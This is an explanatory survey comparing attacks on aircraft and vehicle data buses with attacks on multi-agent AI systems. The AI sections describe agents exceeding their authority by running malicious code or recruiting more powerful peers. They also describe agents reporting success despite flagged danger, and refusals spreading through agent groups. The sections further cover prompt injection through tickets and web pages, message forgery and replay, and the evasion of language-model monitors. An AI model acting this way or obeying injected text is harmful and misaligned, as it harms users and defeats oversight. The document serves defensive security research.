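Lviv, Natanz and the American controllers were all in service. The published evidence on aircraft buses comes from laboratories.

On 30 July 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in an alert, *CAN Bus Network Implementation in Avionics*, that someone with unsupervised physical access to an aircraft could attach a device to its CAN bus and feed false readings to the instruments, including altitude, airspeed and engine data. A pilot relying on those instruments could not tell the false readings from real ones and might lose control. CISA advised owners to restrict access to their aircraft, and manufacturers to consider filtering and separating the network as carmakers had begun to do.

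The alert was based on *Investigating CAN Bus Network Integrity in Avionics Systems* by Kiley (2019) of the security company Rapid7. Kiley bought components of two commercial systems popular with pilots of small aircraft, connected them on a bench as the manufacturers instructed, and attached a computer to the bus. The team recorded the traffic, resent individual frames and watched what changed, much as Koscher and colleagues had done with cars.

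Forged frames produced false oil pressure readings on both systems, and false oil and cylinder temperatures on one of them. On the other, the researchers could replay or forge messages to make the main display show the wrong altitude, heading or airspeed, and they could switch the autopilot on and off. The genuine sensors kept transmitting, but most CAN equipment treats the latest message with a given identifier as the valid one, so a flood of false frames overrides the genuine readings.

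Kiley assumed that an attacker had at least brief, unsupervised access to the wiring, and acknowledged that this is difficult to get. He ran the tests on a bench and did not examine airport security. One of the two systems could exchange data with an iPad, and one or both had Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a card slot, but Kiley did not try to reach the bus through any of these. The results show what an attacker can do once on the bus, but not how often anyone could gain access to it.

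The findings also don't carry over to airliners. AIN's *Putting the CAN Bus Hack into Context* (2019) points out that the Airbus A380 uses CAN for entertainment systems, not for vital avionics. Some light aircraft, both certified and experimental, have flight instruments that rely on CAN.

### Laboratory attacks on MIL-STD-1553

A terminal on the military bus cannot verify that a command came from the bus controller. In *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (2017), Stan, Elovici and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University and the avionics company Astronautics tested how a malicious unit could exploit this. They used genuine bus hardware of the kind found in operational aircraft, with ordinary PCs in place of the avionics.

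They assumed an attacker who could tamper with a component at some stage of its life, from development and supply to maintenance, or connect a false one. They judged that this would take a highly skilled attacker, such as a state. Once on the bus, the component needs no further contact with the attacker and can stay inactive until a particular place or event triggers it.

One test network had 19 components, including 16 honest terminals. The bus controller normally collects data from one terminal and sends data on to the others. The compromised unit waited for a gap in the schedule and sent false data, which overwrote the genuine data in the receivers' memory. Another network, with four components, simulated a critical operation that a user could start. When it began, the compromised unit posed as the bus controller and broadcast false data, and the operation failed. A third attack caused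 a denial of service.

The designers of MIL-STD-1553 intended its redundancy for faults. The bus has a backup channel for messages that fail to get through on the main one, but a forged message does get through, so the bus never uses the backup. The standard also allows several terminals to be capable of acting as controller, with only one active at a time, so that another can take over if the active one fails. The compromised unit in these tests was one of these terminals. Each spare controller added for reliability could also impersonate the active one.

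But the rigid schedule also helps the defence. Stan and colleagues built a monitor that learns which message normally follows which, and at what interval, and raises an alarm when a message breaks the pattern. It caught all three attacks, though this was a modest test because the team had devised the attacks themselves. They also ran the monitor on recordings from a real system, but these contained no attacks, so they could only show how often it raised false alarms.

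*AnoMili* (2022) adds a component around each unit's existing bus hardware to prevent spoofing. The design is based on the view that ordinary firewalls and access controls are poorly suited to this bus, and that many of the older systems connected to it cannot be changed.

### Replacing the transmitter on ARINC 429

An attacker cannot simply join an ARINC 429 link, because each pair of wires has one transmitter. In *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus*, Wool and Gilboa Markevich (2020) connected two transmitters to the same pair, which halved the signal voltage and made legitimate communication fail. Malware also cannot turn a receiver into a transmitter, which is an advantage over CAN.

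An attacker with brief physical access can still replace the genuine transmitter, or disconnect it while another device sends, and the receivers will accept the new device's data. Wool and Gilboa Markevich call this a "technician attack". Protection is hard to add because each word holds only 19 bits of data, usually too few for a secure message authentication code.

Trask, Movit and colleagues (2024), in *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, carried out such an attack on real avionics at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. A flight simulator fed data to a Honeywell terrain-warning unit, which was linked by ARINC 429 to a Garmin cockpit display. The researchers flew the simulated aircraft low and recorded the genuine warnings. They then simulated an approach to Washington's Dulles airport in thick cloud.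 At a chosen position, a relay disconnected the warning unit and connected a commercial test device, which replayed the recording.

By default, the display switches to a terrain map when a warning arrives, which makes sense if a collision is imminent. The repeated warnings kept it there, so the pilot lost the moving map used for navigation. The terrain picture stayed correct because it came over a different bus. The pilot would therefore have faced constant warnings that the picture did not support. The only in-flight remedy the researchers knew of was to restart the display twice, once to turn off terrain warnings and again to load the new setting.

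Every replayed word was genuine, including its parity bit. The warnings were false only because the aircraft was no longer near the ground, and an ordinary ARINC word contains nothing that would let the display detect that. The display accepted both devices' signals, even though the warning unit's voltage changed at about 5 volts per microsecond and the test device's at just under 1, a difference clearly visible on an oscilloscope.

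Wool and Gilboa Markevich had already built a detector based on such electrical differences. In laboratory trials it recognised a substituted transmitter in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to catch a technician's device during checks before take-off. It only detects a change of hardware, so it would miss false positions sent by a legitimate navigation unit, whose electrical signal would be the expected one. Trask and colleagues point out that the terrain unit would then calculate its warnings from bad data and send false data itself, though no one had tampered with it.

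### Physical access, redundancy and the record in service

None of these aircraft studies reports a forged or replayed bus message on an aircraft in service. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred on military aircraft, because their operators have good reason to keep such an event secret, but it is stronger evidence for civil aircraft. Airline crews have reported false GPS positions since 2023, sometimes followed by false terrain warnings. In those cases the false signals came by radio from outside the aircraft, and the aircraft's buses carried the resulting positions like any other reading.

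Aviation organisations responded to the 2019 alert mostly by pointing out that access to aircraft is restricted. AIN called an attack "highly unlikely", and CAN in Automation, the industry body for the bus, agreed because access to aircraft is regulated. The American aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA also stressed, in *DHS issues alert on potential avionics vulnerability*, that an attacker would need unsupervised physical access. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that Rapid7 had found no new vulnerability, because CAN has never had authentication. The business aviation association NBAA (2019) noted that Rapid7 had announced the research in a promotional post for a hacker convention.

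According to Flying's *DHS Issues Warning On Cybersecurity In Light Aircraft*, regulators had recognised the threat for decades and set special security conditions for aircraft systems. The magazine advised owners to keep unauthorised people away from the avionics during maintenance.

Access control greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, and it probably explains much of the clean public record. It protects less against people with legitimate access. Trask and colleagues count technicians, airport employees and suppliers among those who could tamper with a bus, and argue that the need for physical access "should not be mistaken for a security feature". Kiley accepts that access is hard to get, but objects to a design that has no other protection. Access control also becomes less effective whenever a manufacturer connects the avionics to a tablet or a wireless network, as happened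 with cars.

Redundancy helps less when the duplicate units share a wire. On one of the two CAN systems, Kiley changed the displayed attitude (the aircraft's orientation) by sending messages as if from attitude sensors that did not exist. Adding real sensors to the same bus would not stop an attacker from inventing more false ones. With ARINC 429, each source has its own wires, so an attacker has to replace both transmitters, or corrupt something both depend on, to make two altitude readings agree on a false value. A standby instrument with its own sensor and no connection to the bus gives the pilot an independent reading, though the pilot still has to notice any disagreement and decide which instrument to believe.

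## Forged and altered messages between AI agents

On an ARINC 429 link, the wiring identifies the unit sending data to a cockpit display. An AI agent has to rely on other evidence of who wrote a message, ranging from a name typed in front of a sentence to a cryptographic credential.

### How agents establish who is speaking

In a shared transcript, the model can identify a sender only by a name written as text, so another participant can impersonate that sender by writing the same name in the same format. The address field in the truck protocol J1939 has the same defect.

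Many systems also give each agent a role description. The payments agent's standing instructions might say that approvals come from the relay. Such instructions affect how the model interprets a message, but they don't verify where the message came from.

Other systems infer who sent a message from the order of work. MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company, passes a project through agents acting as product manager, architect, project manager and engineer, in that order. Each agent assumes that whatever arrives from the previous step is the previous agent's work. This assumption is sound as long as the program running the workflow controls every hand-over, much as ARINC 429 is sound as long as the wiring stays as installed.

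Agents that run on separate machines normally use access tokens. In A2A, the credential travels in the header of the web request, not in the message, according to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, an unofficial copy of the protocol's documentation. The server's software can therefore identify the caller, but the model, which reads the message, can't do so unless the developer passes it the verified name. Sample requests in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* use a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

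A message broker, a program through which many agents exchange messages, is more like a bus. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes such a system, in which each message carries labelled text fields, including the user's name, the reply address and a token that the system's entry point signs for each task. The signed token is evidence of where the task came from, but the receiver can't rely on the user's name without comparing it with the token.

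A signed agent card helps a client identify the agent it is about to call, but does not identify the caller. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the signature lets the client confirm that the card came from its claimed domain. Without that check, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the network address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks has described this attack, and adds that A2A has no standard registry in which a client could look up the genuine card. API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that even with a signature, the operator must decide which keys to trust and what to do when the check fails.

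### What A2A and MCP require

A2A's documentation treats remote agents as ordinary business web applications and relies on their existing security. Version 1.0 requires servers to authenticate every request and production systems to use encrypted connections, according to *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial wiki page. Signing the agent card is optional. Each server's developer decides what an authenticated caller may do.

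MCP requires less. The 2025 versions of its specification made authorization optional, but a server that used it had to reject requests without a valid token.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of five agent protocols and separates what each requires from what it recommends or leaves out. The table combines its findings on A2A and MCP with the rules above.

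| Control | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Check the caller's credential | Required | Required where the server uses authorization |
| Prove that a declared ability is genuine | Optional card signature | Not specified |
| Obtain the user's consent | Not required | Recommended |
| Log security events | Not required | Recommended |
| Limit how far an agent may pass on its authority | Not specified | Not applicable |
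| Remove harmful content from tool output | Not applicable | Required |
| Cancel credentials when a session ends | Not required | Not specified, though limits on token lifetime are recommended |

Zheng and colleagues tested A2A software from before version 1.0, so some of the A2A entries may be out of date. Version 1.0 lets an agent pause a task until it receives a credential or a person's approval. Ghumare notes that pausing a task does not authorise anything, and that an approval given during one pause does not cover later messages in the same task.

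Neither the role nor the token shows that a message is new. The sample messages in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* have an identifier but no sending time, and the timestamps in its examples mostly record when a task changed state. A receiver could keep a list of identifiers and refuse repeats. It needs some such safeguard even without an attacker, because A2A lets an agent deliver the same notification more than once in case the first attempt fails. If the payments agent starts a refund whenever it receives notice that a check is complete, a duplicate notification could make it pay twice.

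### What the protocol analyses found

Zheng and colleagues turned the written rules of five protocols into mathematical models and had a program search for sequences of up to twelve operations that break any of eleven security properties. Where they could, they then ran those sequences against real software. The protocols failed 35 of the 45 checks that applied, and the software tests confirmed 12 of those failures.

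Most of these failures break none of the protocol's own rules. A2A passed the checks on message format, sessions and the caller's identity, but problems arose after the caller was identified. In one sequence, an agent receives authority for a task and passes on more authority than it received. A2A's rules did not forbid this, so Zheng and colleagues count it as a gap in the design.

The MCP specification says that servers must clean up the output of tools before returning it, but the official software library did not enforce this rule and passed on all five hostile texts in the test. The duty falls on whoever builds a server, so a library that leaves the job to its users has not clearly broken the rule. It is also unclear what would count as clean, since any sentence might influence a model.

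More failures appeared when two protocols worked together. Across eight pairings, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. One of the protocols, ANP, has verified identities and end-to-end encryption, but when it was connected to A2A, nothing limited the authority that one agent passed to the next.

Zheng and colleagues assumed that encrypted connections work, so their results don't cover interception. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, considered it and judged A2A highly vulnerable to tampering because it does not require a signature on each message. Encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection. If a company's gateway decrypts traffic and sends it on over a new connection, whoever controls the gateway can change the messages.

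That argument is sound, but Louck and colleagues based their verdict on earlier papers instead of tests. They also contradict themselves elsewhere, writing that A2A uses signatures to ensure message integrity. Version 1.0 of A2A defines signatures for cards but not for ordinary messages. They also warn that replay is possible because A2A doesn't limit how long a token stays valid, so a thief could use a stolen one to repeat a hotel booking.

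The tests also covered two other protocols, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and CORAL. ACP lets agents sign the parts of a message but does not require it, and the tests found serious integrity flaws when strict checking was switched off. CORAL had a sounder design for checking messages, but its public software did not properly authenticate connections when agents joined. The comparison shows why a system should not be judged by its specification alone.

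Tool names create a related weakness, because MCP does not require a check that ties a tool to its provider (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*). When an agent is connected to several servers, its software must choose which one receives a call, and it may choose the wrong one. A CAN identifier likewise does not verify which device sent a message. The paper also examines Agora, a protocol that assumes all participants cooperate and defines no attacker.

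### Replacing the messages to one agent

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do by controlling the messages that reach a single agent. The attacker knew the task, but not how the agents were connected or which models they used, and could not alter any agent, tool or other link. The attacker used a separate language model to read the intercepted messages and send the victim instructions, which it revised as the conversation went on.

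The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. They answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and wrote short programs. In some tests the attacker wanted a particular bad result, either a wrong answer or an extra function that scans the user's files. In others the aim was to make the whole system refuse to help. These are some of the success rates in AutoGen:

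| Arrangement of agents | Wrong biology answer | Unwanted function in a program | Refusal to answer biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Six in a tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Three, all connected | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Four, connected at random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

A chain is easy to corrupt because every later agent depends on what the victim passes on. When all the agents can talk to one another, the others can object to a plainly wrong answer. They objected much less to the extra function, probably because the program still worked.

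Discussion also protected the system less when the attack came late. With three connected agents, attacking the third speaker instead of the second raised the rate of wrong biology answers from 43.9% to 95.3%.

The attack's success also depended on its wording. In the same arrangement, the least persuasive version succeeded 13.6% of the time and the most persuasive 43.9%. A door unit on a CAN bus obeys every well-formed forged frame, whereas a forged message to an agent also has to be persuasive enough for the model to act on it. In tests by He and colleagues, agents with stronger models resisted better, and a stronger attacking model succeeded more often. The size of the attacking model's effect is uncertain because the paper gives the same 43.9% figure for two different attacking models.

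The high refusal rates are less surprising than they look, because anyone who controls all of an agent's incoming messages could stop its work by withholding them. It is more interesting that one agent's refusal so often led the whole group to refuse.

He and colleagues then attacked two complete systems for writing software. MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, produced the unwanted function in all of its own software tasks, whichever of its four agents was the victim. On standard programming problems, the attack succeeded 75.7% to 99.2% of the time. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time through the agents playing the chief technology officer and the programmer, which take part in the coding. It never worked through the chief executive or the chief product officer, because ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, which leaves less room for a stray request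 and requires no cryptography.

### Small changes in the presence of a monitor

The messages in that experiment were not subtle. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could do better by making small changes over several rounds while a language model monitored the messages. The monitor checked whether each message suited its supposed sender, was relevant to the task and looked free of malicious content.

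The agents and the monitor both ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The attacker used a much smaller model from the same family. The researchers had trained it to plan a series of changes and to leave messages alone when a change would be too obvious. The altered messages stayed close to the originals in meaning and wording.

Across six sets of tasks and three arrangements of agents, the attack succeeded between 71.8% and 95.3% of the time. Its stealth score, which reflects how much got past a fairly simple monitor, was between 67.5% and 82.6%, so the monitor missed most of this careful attack. Yan and colleagues also tested a blunter attack designed by He and colleagues. When used to cause a particular bad result, it succeeded 47.6% to 81.8% of the time, but its stealth score was only 29.6% to 48.5%, so the monitor detected much of it.

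Yan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's goal appears in the final output. A monitor with the power to stop the work might still have blocked some of these attacks. Suppose each altered message has a 75% chance of passing the monitor, independently of the others. Three altered messages in a row would then all pass only about 42% of the time (0.75³). An operator who halts the system at the first alarm might catch most of these attacks, but would also stop the system for false alarms.

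The attacking model also chose its own goal for each task, so it could pick an achievable one. The attack it was compared with had a fixed goal, so their success rates are not fully comparable. Without the training, success fell to between 31.9% and 36.3%.

### Cars that cooperate in natural language

In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose messages have physical consequences. The agents drove simulated cars in groups of four and told one another in ordinary sentences what they saw and intended to do. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers tested 32 dangerous situations. Three of the attacks also occur on the buses: blocking messages, delaying or replaying them, and changing their content. In another, the attacker added nonexistent cars so that several cars would seem to agree on a false report.

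The driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other errors. A higher score is better.

| Condition | Driving score | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without an attack | 55.94 | – |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | – |
| Blocked messages | 39.60 | – |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30 | 46.26 |
| Altered content | 30.31 | 51.27 |
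| Altered content and invented cars | 35.13 | 52.62 |

The cars drove worse with altered messages than with no messages at all. They still drove better with delayed or replayed messages than on their own, since an old report of a parked lorry is usually still true. Blocking messages caused the most collisions between vehicles, an average of 1.49, compared with 1.04 when the cars did not cooperate and 0.51 when cooperation worked normally.

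Adding invented cars did not make the altered content more harmful, but did make it a little easier to detect. This suggests that false reports are easier to detect when they come from several sources than from one.

The defence used language models to look for malicious content, compare each message with the car's own observations, and compare the cars' reports with one another. It recovered most of the loss from altered content but little of the loss from replay. Its detection score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 62.25% for altered content and 33.43% for delayed or replayed messages. The gap is expected because an old message was true when a car sent it and contains nothing odd. A protected time stamp would identify old messages far more easily than a model's judgement, but Gao and colleagues leave such protection to future work.

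The defence was also slow. The models tested needed 0.7 to 3.1 seconds per check, while the task allows 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. Faster models may close that gap, but the smallest ones tested were not much quicker and detected almost nothing.

### How realistic the attacker's access is

All three experiments gave the attacker control of messages from the start, so their success rates measure what happens after a breach, not how likely a breach is.

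For many systems, it makes little sense to assume an attacker has this access. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that agents in AutoGen and MetaGPT usually communicate through function calls or between processes on one computer. Those messages don't cross a network where an attacker could intercept them. An attacker who can alter the data inside a running program can generally also alter the agents or call the refund tool directly, without having to persuade an agent.

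He and colleagues have distributed systems in mind, where agents run on different servers, and they compare the attacker to an eavesdropper. But an eavesdropper can only read messages. To replace them on a properly encrypted connection, an attacker must control one end or something in the middle that both ends trust, such as a message broker, a gateway that decrypts traffic, or a database that stores a shared transcript. An attacker who takes over one of them has roughly the position that these experiments assume, and often a better one, because the same component handles many agents' messages.

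Cars that communicate by radio are a more natural target, since anyone nearby can transmit. An attacker with suitable equipment can block the channel or record a broadcast, but can easily impersonate one or more cars only if the receivers don't check credentials. Existing vehicle-to-vehicle radio standards already provide for signed messages.

### Outsiders who could speak as an agent

The best-known public case involved an exposed database rather than interception. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened in January 2026. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change records in its database without logging in. The database held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to identify themselves, along with private messages and about 35,000 email addresses.

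Anyone who copied an agent's token could post as that agent. An outsider could also rewrite existing posts, and every agent that read them would have seen the original author's name above the false text. The operators closed the gap within hours of hearing from Wiz. The finding does not show how many outsiders used it.

The site was vulnerable because one database stored everything needed to impersonate any agent on it. Encrypting the connections or checking the token on every post would not have helped, because the stolen tokens were genuine.

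In January 2026 the security company AppOmni described a flaw in software from ServiceNow, which many large companies use to handle requests from staff. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee and direct the company's AI agents. ServiceNow had given all its customers' systems the same built-in secret, and it linked accounts by email address alone. It had already fixed the flaw in October 2025. The outsider impersonated a person, not an agent, but the receiving agent has the same difficulty either way. The shared secret also has the same weakness as a group key on a bus.

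OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" as ASI07 in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025. The category covers messages that agents exchange without adequate authentication, integrity protection or checks on meaning, so that an attacker can intercept, forge or alter them. Stolen and misused credentials, as at Moltbook, fit better under ASI03, which covers the abuse of identity and privilege.

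### Which bus failures recur

Spoofing is the bus attack that recurs most directly among AI agents. If agents recognise one another by a name in the text, an outsider who can write to the same transcript, forum or message queue can impersonate one of them without special access to the network. Systems that check a token for each request are better protected than CAN or Modbus, but anyone who steals a token can still impersonate its owner.

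Replay attacks are also possible between AI agents, but they are harder than on a CAN bus. An encrypted connection normally rejects a recorded message that someone on the network sends again, which a CAN bus can't do. But a component that handles messages after decryption, or someone with a stolen token, can still repeat them, and the receiving agent may have no record that it has already acted. Whether this does any harm depends on the action. For example, reading a stock level twice is harmless, but issuing a $120 refund twice loses another $120.

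An attacker can also silence an agent, but not in the same way as on CAN, because there is no priority rule to exploit or error counter to drive up. The nearest equivalent is the refusal that spread through the groups in He and colleagues' experiments. As in the bus-off attack, a healthy participant stops working because of a mechanism its designers added for safety.

Researchers in this area have most closely studied attacks that alter messages between agents in transit. These attacks need the rarest conditions, because the attacker must control a broker, a gateway or one end of the connection. Most people who want to mislead an agent can more easily put false or hostile text where a genuine agent will read it and pass it on under its own name.

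## Genuine senders that pass on false or hostile content

Even a refund request that the relay signed can be wrong, because the relay might have taken a false approval from a support ticket the customer wrote. Something similar happens on a bus when an attacker controls a unit with valid keys, or when a healthy unit calculates its output from bad data.

### Compromised units on a CAN bus

An attacker who takes over one of a car's control units can make it send false values under its own identifiers. For instance, a wheel-speed sensor can report 30 when the true speed is 50. The attacker can also make the unit pose as another one.

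*A Survey and Comparative Analysis of Security Properties of CAN Authentication Protocols* (Lotto, Marchiori and colleagues, 2024) compares 15 proposed schemes for authenticating CAN messages. It excludes cases where a unit sends false values under its own identifiers, because authentication alone can neither prevent nor detect them. The unit is entitled to send those frames and holds the right key.

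All 15 schemes stop impersonation by a device without a key, such as the one that car thieves connected behind a headlight. By the survey's count, only half also stop a compromised unit from sending messages that belong to another unit. Only five count as fully secure, which requires stopping this even when the compromised unit is one of the intended receivers. With a shared key, such a receiver can make valid tags as well as check them.

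The five schemes avoid this in several ways. LinAuth gives each pair of units its own key, so the sender must compute a separate tag for every receiver. AuthentiCAN uses public-key cryptography, and CaCAN leaves all the checking to one monitoring unit.

The categories are less clear-cut than the counts suggest. In the survey's table, only four schemes fail outright against a compromised unit that poses as another. Several more pass only if the carmaker groups the keys carefully, or only with some probability because their tags are short. MaCAN, for example, uses a 32-bit tag and keeps a key for 48 hours. An attacker who guesses once every 20 milliseconds can make 8.64 million guesses in that time, which gives about a 1 in 500 chance of matching one of the 2³² possible tags. CaCAN ranks among the five secure schemes, although its tag has only 8 bits and a single guess has a 1 in 256 chance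 of being right.

Protection against outsiders works well against car theft, where the thief uses a foreign device, but less well against remote attacks, which usually begin with a unit that belongs to the car and has a wireless connection.

A unit can also send false data when nobody has tampered with it. The terrain-warning unit does this when it works from false positions, and an AI agent can do much the same after reading a hostile document.

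### How hostile text passes through an honest agent

Prompt injection is the placing of text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the case of the lamp, it could work like this:

1. The customer writes a support ticket that includes a false note of approval and a request to arrange payment.
2. The records agent reads the ticket as part of its normal work. Its model receives the ticket and its own task as one stretch of text, and treats the planted request as part of the task.
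3. The records agent reports to the relay that a manager has approved the refund and that payment should follow.
4. The relay trusts the records agent and condenses the report. The fact that the customer wrote the note disappears.
5. The payments agent checks the relay's credentials, finds them in order, and pays.

Every agent in the chain is genuine, and nobody has intercepted a message. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the case this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *PCM* (2026), a proposal for verifiable messages between agents, therefore assumes that an attacker fully controls the sender.

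The payments agent can correctly answer four of the five questions for a receiver and still lose the money, because it can't determine whether Ruth Keller approved anything.

### Tests with hostile web pages and files

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether a web page or a file could lead a group of agents to run harmful code on the user's computer. The tests used three frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, close to their default settings. In a typical system, an orchestrator assigned work to separate agents that browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. The attacker controlled none of these agents, but prepared the page or file that the user asked the system to look at.

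The hostile content imitated an error report, with text stating that the system could open a file only by running it. The agent that read this text passed it on as the result of its own work. The orchestrator uses such reports to decide what to do next, so it told the code-running agent to run the file. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the content that agents produce from the status and error reports used to direct their work. The models received both as text and could not tell them apart.

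The table compares two ways of trying to trigger the same harmful action. Either the user requests it openly, or the system visits a web page that leads it to the harmful file. The ranges cover results across orchestrators.

| Model behind the agents | Ran the code when the user asked | Ran the code after visiting the page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 14–88% |
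| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 2–60% |

GPT-4o never ran the code when asked to, but systems built on it did so in most of the trials with the web page. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gave little protection when the request came as another agent's report. Ordinary prompt injection, which addresses a single agent, worked at most 1% of the time in the same systems.

Averaged over the models, the web page attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are rough. For one AutoGen arrangement, the paper gives 58%, but the four models' rates average about 77%.

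In some failures, an agent noticed the danger and put a warning in the content, but the next agent acted on the status report. In several runs with Crew AI, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In a run with AutoGen, one agent refused to write harmful code, so a second agent wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

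*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hostile messages can pass for legitimate tasks because agent communication typically lacks cryptographic authentication. This accounts for forged messages, but nobody forged a message in these tests, so the same code would have run even if every agent had signed every report.

### ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

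In November 2025 AppOmni published a similar finding about a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. It is separate from the ServiceNow flaw that AppOmni described two months later. Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over work they can't complete alone. According to AppOmni, three default settings make this possible: the underlying model supports it, the software groups agents on the same channel into one team, and it marks each new agent as discoverable.

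Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a ServiceNow user who could write support tickets but not read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket with hidden instructions in its description. When an administrator later asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a more powerful agent. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

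The attack worked because the agents acted with the administrator's rights, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got the agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email. An agent with few tools could therefore do whatever the best-equipped agent could do. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that, in systems that combine A2A with MCP, a compromised agent can likewise reach a peer's tools by delegating work to it.

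ServiceNow confirmed that its agents behaved as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed on that point, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, and its account describes its own tests, not thefts by real attackers. AppOmni also notes that the attack fails if a person must approve each sensitive step.

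### Measured rates of spread

Research on text that spreads from agent to agent began with self-copying prompts, and Triedman and colleagues summarise two early studies. In 2024 Lee and Tiwari found that such a prompt led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a self-copying email that spread through a simulated company whose email programs used language models. Its success varied with the model and with how the programs retrieved old messages.

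*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports later experiments on trust between agents, in which every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it. The models still answered the user's questions correctly, so the user saw nothing odd.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) compares 14 kinds of attack on one system of six agents. Hostile instructions in outside material, such as documents and replies from other services, succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 19% for instructions in the user's own input. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that cascaded through several agents succeeded 28% of the time but did the most harm when they worked, because one agent's failure spread to the whole system.

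Rates were higher in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), which covers 1,080 attacks on systems running on three models. Prompt injection succeeded in 61% to 72% of cases, and the hostile text crossed four to six hand-overs before it reached any stage that could have stopped it. The paper concludes that the arrangement of the agents matters more than the choice of model. Its figures need some caution because it reports that every kind of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, but also that one kind trailed the most successful by 25 percentage points, which would put that kind below 50%.

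Hostile text spreads less easily when each agent has to reproduce it. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured this with five models in 2,250 trials, and in another 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains averaged more than four hops when agents passed on a link or a file, which kept the text identical. When the model wrote the message afresh, the wording drifted, success per hop fell to 74%, and chains averaged three hops. At that rate, if each hop is independent, a chain has about a 22% chance of surviving five hops (0.74⁵).

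*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found the same weakening with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack spread better when an outside server restored the hostile text at every hop than when it relied on the agents' own copies.

When a relay rewrites a message, it therefore garbles instructions that must stay intact to spread, but it also removes the original author's signature and puts its own name on whatever remains. A false approval probably survives rewriting better than a self-copying prompt, because only a name and an amount have to stay intact.

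In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed. One agent gave the secret away, but the other two did not repeat it. Attempts to make the agents break other rules succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time. Against a system connected by A2A, two prompts each failed in all five attempts, but when the researchers repeated one of them up to 15 times, it worked in three out of five cases. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that an attacker who can retry has much better odds than the single-attempt success rate implies.

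No single rate describes the risk, because the studies differ in their models, attacker goals and definitions of success. In all of them, honest agents sometimes passed on hostile text, and the recipient rarely had an independent reason to doubt it.

### Why a bus receiver can reject an impossible value

Engineers fix the meaning and range of a bus frame in advance. If a frame reports the car's speed, the receiver's software already has the unit, the highest possible value and the fastest rate at which the value can change. Even under very hard braking, at about 9.8 metres per second squared, a car loses about 0.35 km/h in ten milliseconds. A reading that drops from 50 to 0 km/h between two frames ten milliseconds apart must therefore be wrong. Testing a reading against such limits is called a plausibility check, and it works on messages from compromised units as well as broken ones.

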